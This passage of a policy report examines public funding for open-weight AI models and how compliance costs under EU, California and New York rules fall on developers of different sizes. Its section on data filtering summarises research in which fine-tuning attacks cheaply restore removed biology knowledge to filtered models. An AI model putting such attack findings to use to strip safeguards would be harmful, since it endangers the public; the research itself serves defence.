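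Researchers and educators at American universities, nonprofits and public agencies can apply for NAIRR awards, as can start-ups and small businesses with federal grants, according to *NAIRR Program*, a page from ALCF, a government supercomputing centre. Awards last twelve months, and suitable projects include open-source models for specific applications and research on AI safety. NSF counts more than 800 research projects since 2024, but the count doesn't show how many published a model.

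Britain has a similar programme, the AI Research Resource. In a round that closed in January 2026, UKRI, the national research funder, offered awards of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU hours (a GPU hour is an hour on one AI chip) to universities, charities and companies of any size. Large companies have to cover more of a project's cost. In industrial research, the award can make up 70% of the cost of a small firm's project but only 50% of a large firm's. Newcomers can start with a separate UKRI award of up to 10,000 GPU hours.

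Even 150,000 hours is modest by the standards of AI training. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is 40% of an Nvidia H100's peak speed, the largest award provides:

150,000 × 3,600 × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about a fifteenth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. It is enough for small models, fine-tuning and safety experiments, but far too little for a frontier model.

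### Grants for whole models

In 2025 NSF committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the nonprofit lab that makes the OLMo models. Peddie reports in *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program* that over five years Ai2 and four partner universities will build models for science and publish the training data as well as the weights. Other researchers benefit by using what Ai2 releases, not by applying for a share of the money.

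The project's computers came online in May 2026. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that the project had by then supported Molmo 2, a model that analyzes video, and nine new datasets. An 8-billion-parameter version of Molmo 2 beat the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on key tests. Ai2 also estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work rather than the final model. If a developer publishes only weights, other labs have to repeat much of that exploration. Ai2 has an interest in this argument, but it is a good reason for funders to ask for data, code and failed experiments as well as weights.

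In Switzerland, two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre CSCS trained their own model, Apertus, on a public supercomputer. Anyone may use the model, including commercially. In July 2026 the three institutions released version 1.5, which can process images and sound as well as text (ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, 2026).

After a year, the Swiss model Apertus had more than 4 million downloads and at least 70 known deployments, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. Its training data cover more than 1,800 languages, including Romansh, but the original 70-billion-parameter model is well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at Artificialy, a company that works with Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models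 at release.

A newer American commitment is the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which the Energy Department launched in August 2026 to produce open-weight models for scientific research. The launch notice, *U.S. Department of Energy Launches the Genesis Open Models Initiative* (2026), gives no budget. Arcee AI is developing the first model, Genesis-Science-1, and universities, companies, nonprofits and national laboratories can apply to contribute data, tests and expertise. The department does not appear to have released the model by early December.

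The initiative is also a way to share data, since a published model can be trained on scientific records that few outsiders have seen. Some institutions can't hand over their data, so Danish researchers are building on FlexOlmo, a method from Ai2 in which each institution trains one part of a model on its own data and shares that part instead of the data.

### Buying and testing

Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, from a European think tank, recommends that these bodies prefer European open-weight models where control matters, as in cybersecurity and public services. It also recommends that the EU's 19 AI Factories, which provide public computing, favour open-source projects when choosing whom to support. But it does not recommend requiring open models, because closed ones will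 often do the job better.

The canton of Ticino, for example, is moving its automated translation of administrative documents to Apertus. Its migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages, benefits most. The canton chose a task the model is good at and a setting where privacy matters.

Governments can also promise to buy a model that doesn't exist yet. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the US government set performance and safety criteria and pay any American lab whose open-weight model meets them. The promise could help start-ups raise money, since investors are wary of companies that give away their main product. Hedlin thinks the promise would need to be worth tens of billions of dollars, far more than any of the programmes described here.

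Offering developers free testing would cost the government much less. AISI and CAISI already test notable open-weight models at public expense, but mostly after release. Testing before release would be more useful to a small developer, which could still change the model or keep its weights private. Such a service could build on work at the US Department of Energy, where a team in the Genesis Mission is developing open tools to test models for safety and scientific validity, according to the department's *Models Team Fact Sheet*.

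### Safety conditions on public money

None of these programmes appears to require a test for dangerous capabilities before a recipient publishes weights. UKRI's assessors consider how applicants will manage ethical risks. The US Department of Energy runs five checks on contributions to its open models, covering matters such as scientific fit and rights to the data.

In the US Department of Energy's own system, Genesis-Science-1 will run approved tools in isolated environments, and people will approve decisions about safety and security. The department's *About Genesis-Science-1* acknowledges that each institution using the weights will have to design and enforce its own controls.

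Suppose Wren, the imaginary small developer, applies for a public grant. The contract could require Wren to document how much training data it filtered and how much compute the filtering took. Casper and colleagues find that developers often leave out these details. The contract could also require Wren to give the finished model to a government institute for tests that include harmful fine-tuning. If the risk they measured fell below an agreed level, Wren would publish the weights. Otherwise, it would offer hosted access or allow only vetted researchers to download the model, as some medical databases do with their data.

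A funder also needs something left to withhold when the test results arrive.

| Form of support | What the developer has received when the model is ready to test | What the funder can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Nearly all of it | Time for the next project |
| Grant paid in instalments | Most of the money | The last instalment |
| Shared data | All of it | Later versions |
| Promise to buy | Nothing | The whole payment |

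UKRI holds back part of an award until a newcomer shows that its plan works, but that check comes in the first month, long before there is a model to test. A promise to buy gives officials the most influence, but only a developer with other money can wait for payment. A grant with a large last instalment is probably the best compromise for a company like Wren. The contract could also forbid publication before the test, although a lawsuit for breach would not undo the release.

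### When a developer declines

A developer that turns down public support has only its ordinary legal duties. Suppose the tests and delay would cost any developer $3 million. Wren would accept them for a $10 million grant. Osprey, the imaginary large developer, is offered only $2 million worth of computing time, so it declines and publishes its model on its own terms.

Safety conditions therefore mainly affect developers that depend on public money, and most of these are well behind the frontier. A developer with a very capable model can usually find other investors. Stricter conditions would reach even fewer developers, because Wren would also refuse public money if the conditions cost it $12 million. Conditions can show whether a test is practical before a legislature makes it compulsory, but they can't replace legal duties for the most dangerous models.

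American public funders should probably limit their conditions to the model they pay for. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. If weights count as speech, a condition covering all of Wren's models could conflict with that rule.

### Filtering the training data

Public money can also pay for research into safeguards that stay in the weights. The best-known example is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a project of AISI and the nonprofit lab EleutherAI. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model is harder to fine-tune for harm if it has never been trained on the dangerous material. It used knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself as a stand-in for that material.

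The researchers built a two-stage filter. A program searched every document for terms from a list and let through those with fewer than two, which made up more than 90% of the documents. A small language model then read the rest and removed those about the target subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. A stricter version skipped the language model and removed everything the program had flagged, which was about 8% of documents in the main training stage.

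They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using filtered or unfiltered data. The filtered models knew much less about the target biology and did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on text about the missing subject. The models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

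The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. A technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped prevent this. But no defence the researchers tried withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

The attack's ten thousand steps used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the attack would cost under $100 for someone who already had a suitable dataset and the skill to use it. Filtering pretraining data is therefore still weak against a competent attacker with the right data, though it is much stronger than the alternatives.

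Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering can keep a model from learning a whole field of science but does little about tendencies such as toxic language. It may not work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It is also hard to do well in many languages, a particular problem for a multilingual model like Apertus.

### What the 2026 research adds

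Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested data filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins but left them about as good with other proteins, and the effect was larger in bigger models. However, most of the drop came from one family, the retroviruses, so a good average can hide weak protection for other virus families.

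Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost ability, and for the largest model this cost $47 to $79 in computing. The result matters for public science programmes because developers usually publish the weights of specialised biology models, which are cheap to modify. It also supports CFG's suggestion that governments protect the specialised data needed for dangerous fine-tuning. Such data can be harder to get than the model, so a funder that shares datasets should keep some of them restricted.

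In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) try to make knowledge that was left out of a model's training data harder to add later. They use medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and first filter medical documents out of the data. Then, every 50 training steps, they use some of the removed documents to adjust the weights so that the model gets worse at predicting medical text.

A model with about 1 billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. In the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, the new method increased the number only threefold, so it may work better as models grow. However, it also left the largest model somewhat worse at biology than filtering alone did.

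Even with a twentyfold increase, the fine-tuning needed to catch up takes little compute. By the 6ND formula for training compute, fine-tuning the largest model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^16 operations, which an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would finish in about half a minute. The model remained worse at medical questions even after catching up on this measure, but these experiments can't show how well the method would protect a model large enough to be dangerous.

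Public computing programmes could help test this. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, as in this study, would take about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or nearly three of Britain's largest awards. A fair test would also need an unfiltered model and one with filtering alone, bringing the total to about eight awards. Most universities would struggle to fund that, but a government could. The Apertus project would be a natural place to run the test because Jaggi is one of its leaders.

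Another technique confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights, which the developer can remove before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that this can produce two models, a full one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. The technique would suit a grant that requires staged access, because vaccine researchers could apply for the full model while the public downloaded the reduced one.

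Funders could also filter a large training dataset once and share the result. The filtering for *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 chips, which is little computing for a government, but a small lab may lack the experts to build the filter. CFG considers research on safeguards for open-weight models underfunded and finds that European funding goes mostly to computing and training.

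### Danger and duplication

Subsidies for open models could spread dangerous capabilities, but there is little sign of this so far with general-purpose models. Apertus is less capable than models anyone can already download, so its marginal risk is probably close to zero. The concern is stronger for specialised scientific models, because a biology model can lead its field with far less compute than a frontier language model needs. Funders should therefore concentrate their testing on scientific models, even small ones.

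The objection that public models duplicate private ones is harder to answer. Moonshot, Alibaba and others give away stronger general models than Apertus. Liip, a Zurich company that tested Apertus for a city information service, had not used it in any client project. Apertus also takes up a significant share of Switzerland's public computing, and the project's community lead acknowledges debate about this. The United States has a similar dispute over the Genesis Mission, which supported 297 projects in its first year (US Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

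A government gains little by funding a weaker version of a model that is already free, so it does better to fund what companies leave out. Singapore's national AI programme used Apertus for one version of its Southeast Asian language models because it needed to know exactly what data the model was trained on, which few private releases make possible. Brookings adds that investors have put far less into open-weight start-ups than into the leading closed labs, so private money may not fill every gap. The best uses of public money are probably complete training data, languages with few speakers, and research on safeguards.

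### Hosted public access

Many people who are free to download a model lack the computing power to run it. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top model overall, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below. Smaller models help, and the Swiss team has published 16 compact ones under the name Apertus Mini. Mozilla also finds that open models are used less in finished products mainly because of poor tools, a problem for large and small companies alike. Technical support of the kind NAIRR's new centre provides may therefore matter as much as access to chips.

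A public body can also run the model for users. CSCS now offers Swiss academics Apertus 1.5 through an API. Petersen reports in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* that the organisation Current AI built a chatbot on Apertus for the wider public in seven weeks. Neither service requires users to own special hardware.

Hosted access is useful for a model that fails its safety test, because the public gets some benefit from the grant while the operator keeps control of the weights. But users lose access if the funding ends, and they have to trust the operator with their data, so a hospital with confidential records may still need its own copy. For models that are safe to publish, a government should ideally pay for both hosting the model and releasing its weights, and include several years of running costs in the original budget.

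## What the rules cost developers of different sizes

Public money lowers the cost of building an open model, and legal duties raise it. Much of the cost of a duty does not depend on the size of the project, so a duty that is trivial for a large developer can decide whether a small one goes ahead. Small developers also bear some of the cost of duties that the law places on someone else, usually the company whose model they build on.

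### Five developers

This section uses five developers as examples. Osprey, the imaginary company with $900 million in revenue, is the frontier developer, and Wren, with $40 million in revenue, is the open-weight start-up. The other three are a university lab that trains small models, a five-person firm in Lyon that fine-tunes Osprey's model for accountants, and a volunteer who modifies models at home and posts them on Hugging Face.

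| Developer | Duties that apply directly | Costs that arrive through other people's models |
|---|---|---|
| Osprey | Safety duties in the EU, California and, from January, New York | Few |
| Wren | Copyright policy and training summary in the EU | Licence terms, if it builds on another model |
| University lab | The same two EU duties if the release is part of a commercial activity, otherwise probably none | Lost research if companies stop publishing weights |
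| Lyon firm | None for the model unless its fine-tuning is very large, but possibly some for its product | Missing documentation, licence bans, withdrawn models |
| Volunteer | Usually none | Licence bans and hosts' removals |

Wren's next model could bring it the same European safety duties as Osprey. The EU's threshold for systemic risk applies regardless of a developer's revenue. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the computing for a training run that reaches the threshold would cost about $7 million, while the European Commission estimates the cost of training at tens of millions of euros. A well-funded start-up could afford either amount.

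New York's exemption for universities has limited effect. It covers them only to the extent that they engage in academic research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), and few universities could afford a training run large enough for the law to apply to them without it.

The EU's open-source waiver shifts some of the cost from one small developer to another. It frees Wren from informing companies that build on its model, so firms like the one in Lyon have to test the model themselves to find out what they need.

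### Fixed costs and growing costs

Some costs are nearly the same for any model, such as getting legal advice on which rules apply, writing a copyright policy and setting up a way to receive reports of problems. Other costs grow with the size of the model, such as running the tests, fine-tuning the model to see whether it can be made harmful, and protecting the weights before release.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) breaks down compliance costs by training compute. The nonprofit, which wanted stricter rules, estimated the costs under a European Parliament draft that was harsher than the final Act and did not exempt open-source models. It assumed San Francisco salaries and an extra evaluation team of five, working for three months on the smallest model and just over five months on the largest.

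| Training compute (FLOP) | Internal evaluations | External evaluations | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 | 0.07% |

Compute rises a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, but the cost of compliance rises by only 72%, so most of that cost is close to fixed.

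The Future Society called these costs negligible, which is fair for the largest models. It is doubtful for the smallest, because the organization assumed that every developer buys its own chips and spends €41 million on staff, a figure derived from half of OpenAI's 2022 staff costs. A lean team that rented computers at Heim and Koessler's prices would pay about $700,000 for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. If it spent another $4 million on salaries and everything else, compliance would add nearly a fifth to its budget. The compliance estimate also leaves out the safety testing that the affected companies were already doing, which a small lab might have to set up from scratch. But a European lab would pay its evaluators much less than San Francisco salaries.

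For standard tests, computing costs less than staff. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, costs several hundred dollars for a frontier model, and a version with images can cost more than $2,200. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives the example of a team that spent $5,000 testing how GPT-4 handled long texts. Testing ten modified versions of a model on four benchmarks at $2,200 a pass would cost $88,000. That would be a minor expense for Osprey, but it could use up a university group's budget for the year. Tests for biological weapons risks also need specialists, so they probably cost much more.

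Official figures supply little of the missing cost data. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment, as quoted by The Future Society, estimated costs for a high-risk AI system, such as a product for a regulated use, and not for a general-purpose model. It put a quality management system at about €330,000 and technical documentation at €20,000 to €30,000. Two widely repeated estimates, of up to €400,000 and up to 17% of development costs, have a similar limitation. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites both, but the 17% comes from a 2021 study, which predates the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

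California's Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) analyzed an earlier version of SB 53 that still required audits. It expected the state's Justice Department to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. The analysis gives no estimate of what developers would pay.

### The same duty on two budgets

Suppose a law requires $1 million of testing and paperwork for each model. That is 20% of the budget for a $5 million project and 0.2% for a $500 million project.

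Suppose also that each project would have earned 16% more than it cost. The large project's profit falls from $80 million to $79 million. The small project would have made $800,000 and would now lose $200,000, so its investors cancel it. A university lab has no profit to lose, but it would have to train a smaller model or find another donor.

Large companies can also spread fixed costs over several models. If $700,000 of the cost of the duty goes to legal work, written procedures and test design, a company that releases seven models a year pays $100,000 per model, while the small developer pays the full $700,000 for its only model.

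A thorough test costs about the same whatever the developer's budget. A duty to spend 0.2% of every budget on safety would therefore leave the small project with too little for one, even though it would look fairer. Its $10,000 might pay for a few benchmark runs, but not for experts to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### Do the rules favour incumbents?

This arithmetic and Europe's experience with its data protection law, the GDPR, both support the claim that compliance favours large, established companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the economic studies of the GDPR. One found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%. Another found that firms stored 26% less data, but that their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. The more robust finding is that small firms bore the cost, while large ones benefited as markets became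 more concentrated.

Newer survey evidence is weaker. Nearly 60% of small European tech companies told a trade group that regulation had delayed their products, according to Jones (2025), *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. But 44% of small American companies said the same, and the US had no comparable federal AI law. The trade group represents start-ups, and its survey was not limited to companies that develop models.

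Small companies can also do well on some of these laws' requirements, such as disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. AI21 Labs and Writer, two of the smaller firms, were in the top group with IBM. That group averaged 78, while the middle group, which included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, averaged 36. Writer and AI21 Labs sell to businesses, which may expect more documentation. Disclosure also costs less than testing a model for dangerous abilities, so the index provides little evidence about whether small firms could afford the tests.

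Uniform duties would probably favour incumbents. The laws in force favour them much less, because they reserve the heaviest duties for the largest models or the richest developers. Developers just above a threshold, such as Wren after a training run of 10^25 FLOP, are most at risk.

### Delayed and withheld releases in Europe

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* provides the best evidence of how developers have behaved. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Of these, 11% came to the EU later than to the United States or not at all, and the figure for Britain was 7%. For Meta's releases, the EU figure was about 26%.

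GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets mainly to regulation, usually data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, although the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months covered by the data. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market.

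News reports often blame European regulation in general, which can hide the differences between laws. In June 2026 Apple delayed its Siri AI in the EU, and Apple and Brussels blamed each other (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). The dispute was about the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, according to Stan's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026), so the delay is not evidence of what duties on model developers cost.

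Some developers of open-weight models have excluded Europe through their licences. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not release a multimodal Llama model, which could handle images, sound, video and text, in the EU. Its spokesperson blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to RightsTech's *Meta won’t release its multimodal Llama AI model in the EU* (2024). The licence for the later Llama 4, quoted in the forum thread *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, withholds rights to its multimodal models from people who live in the EU and companies based there. IntuitionLabs reports that Tencent's current Hunyuan licence excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea.

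The reason for the Llama 4 exclusion is uncertain. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* suggests that the AI Act's requirements motivated it. Data protection law is at least as plausible an explanation, because GovAI found that it was the main barrier and that image, audio and video models seemed to face more obstacles than text models.

GovAI's data end before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, so claims about the effect of enforcement are still mostly predictions. In October, Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights of Muse Wonder (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*), but it may have reasons to wait other than enforcement. There also appears to be no similar count for small developers, and if a start-up quietly dropped a model, researchers would have no delayed release to find.

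### Do exemptions protect small developers?

Small developers that are exempt from duties can still be affected by how larger companies respond to theirs. The Lyon firm has no duties under the AI Act for its fine-tuned model, but it has no licence to build on the multimodal versions of Llama 4. IO+ notes that people in the EU may still use services based on those versions if the services come from outside the EU. An American firm of the same size could therefore sell the Lyon firm's customers a product that the Lyon firm is not allowed to build.

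Exemptions also remove only some duties. A start-up with too little revenue to fall under SB 53's heavier duties must still follow the law's whistleblower rules, report incidents and publish a short transparency report. The transparency report is a small burden because, according to the California State Assembly analysis, a developer can include it in the model card it would probably publish anyway.

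Finding out whether an exemption applies costs money too. *More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter essay written before the bill passed, reads the California bill as placing no duties on firms that fine-tune someone else's model. A reader objected that the bill also counts the computing power used in the original training run. The essay's reading seems better, but a small firm might want a lawyer to confirm it.

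Exemptions therefore protect small developers only partly, although they remove the largest direct costs. The volunteer benefits most from the exemptions and is also the least able to negotiate if a licence or a host's policy changes.

### Do firms stay below the thresholds?

Critics worry that companies will avoid duties under California's law by keeping models just under the compute threshold or arranging their operations to avoid the revenue threshold, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) classifies ways of sidestepping the EU's AI Act while obeying its wording, and argues that high compliance costs and heavy fines together make this attractive. *More on SB 53* compares California's revenue test with a French rule that distorts companies' growth around fifty employees.

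These are reasons to expect avoidance, but none of these sources documents a developer that limited a training run or split a project for this purpose. Avoidance would be hard to detect because many developers no longer disclose their training compute. An efficient model below a threshold is not evidence of avoidance either. DeepSeek, for example, had good reason to save compute when training V3, regardless of European law.

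The incentive to stay below a threshold also varies a lot. The Future Society estimates that compliance costs 0.07% of the investment in a model of 10^26 FLOP, and Osprey is very unlikely to accept a weaker model to save that. Wren has more reason to stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. It would give up only a tenth of the compute needed to reach the EU's threshold, and could save around €1 million on a run with computing costs of about $7 million. If avoidance happens, it is most likely among start-ups near the EU's threshold.

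The laws make it difficult to avoid the rules by splitting up a company or a training run. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so Osprey could not avoid the rules by moving its lab into a subsidiary. It also counts compute from later fine-tuning, so dividing one large run into stages would not help either. But a large company can license another developer's model and customise it. *More on SB 53* predicts that this will become common, mainly because building a frontier model is so expensive even without the law.

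### Remedies and their cost in safety

| Remedy | What small developers save | What it costs in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue test | All of the duties it removes | Dangerous models from small companies escape |
| Phased duties | Time to prepare | Weights published early stay public |
| Shared evaluations | Much of the fixed cost of testing | Many developers have the same blind spots |
| Tests run by a regulator | Nearly all of the testing cost | Queues, and mistakes that affect every developer |
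| Duties on the original developer | Nearly everything, for those who only fine-tune | Nobody may test abilities added later |

California's legislators added a revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to an earlier California State Assembly analysis. The test is easy to apply and saves small companies a lot. But *More on SB 53* objects that a large model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". The essay also quotes the legislature's finding that smaller companies' models may in future pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

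The compute threshold can also miss risky models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's then-latest models, although CAISI's tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Suppose a company with almost no revenue spends $5 million on a biology model, and there is a 2% chance that publishing the weights would lead to $1 billion of damage. A $1 million test would reveal the danger in half of those cases, and the company would then keep the weights private. The test prevents an expected $10 million of damage, so it is worth doing even though it costs a fifth of the budget. A revenue threshold would exempt the company from testing, but requiring it to pay for the test itself might end the project. If the project is valuable, someone other than the company should pay for at least part of the test.

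Phasing in duties gives a new developer time to hire staff and learn the rules. A legislature could delay the paperwork by a year, since a training summary is still useful when it is late. It could still require safety tests from the start, because a developer that published its weights during a grace period could not recall them if a later test found a danger.

Developers can split the fixed costs by sharing evaluations. Suppose 30 small developers each face the $1 million duty, of which $700,000 is fixed and $300,000 pays for running tests on their own models. Separately, they would spend $30 million. If they could share all the fixed work, they would spend $9.7 million, or about $323,000 each, which is 6.5% of a $5 million budget. The real saving would be smaller because each developer would still need some legal advice. A flaw in the shared tests would also affect all 30 models, and the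 test questions would be more likely to leak because more people would handle them.

Automation could reduce the cost further. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) describes growing interest in using language models to check whether AI systems comply with regulations. *EarlyEval* aims to make tests of AI agents cheaper by predicting the outcome before a run finishes. Early prediction seems reasonable for ordinary software tasks but riskier for hacking tests, where the result that matters may be a rare success near the end of a long attack.

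A regulator could run the tests itself and charge small developers nothing. In the example, this would cost the public up to $9.7 million a year, several times what California's Justice Department expected to spend on SB 53. It is the best option for the biology company, because the regulator would test its models whatever the company earns. The regulator would need enough staff to avoid long queues, and it should let outside researchers check its methods, since one flawed test could clear a series of dangerous models.

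The EU already offers small firms some help that involves almost no loss of safety. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) lists priority access to "sandboxes", where companies try out systems under official supervision, along with training, standard templates and channels for questions. Priority access requires an office or branch in the EU, so Wren might not qualify. These measures mostly reduce the cost of understanding the rules, not the cost of testing a model.

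Placing duties on the original developer makes sense for the Lyon firm and the volunteer. Osprey can test its base model once, so the thousands of people who fine-tune it don't each have to repeat the work. But Osprey can't test for a skill that someone adds after release. *More on SB 53* also complained that California's text left unclear whether an original developer must publish a new report after someone else substantially modifies its model. If the law makes Osprey responsible for too much, Osprey may restrict its licence or stop publishing weights, and the small firms the rule was meant to help would lose the model.

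GitHub's *Helping policymakers weigh the benefits of open source AI* recommends regulating complete AI systems and their uses instead of models. This would protect Wren and the volunteer when they only publish weights. But it would shift costs to companies that build products, including the Lyon firm, and do little about a criminal who downloads the weights and never sells a product. A workable division would make the original developer responsible for testing what its model can do and how easily others can modify it. A downstream developer would be responsible only for deliberately adding dangerous abilities or removing safeguards. The Lyon firm would then have no extra duties for teaching a model accountancy, whatever its revenue.
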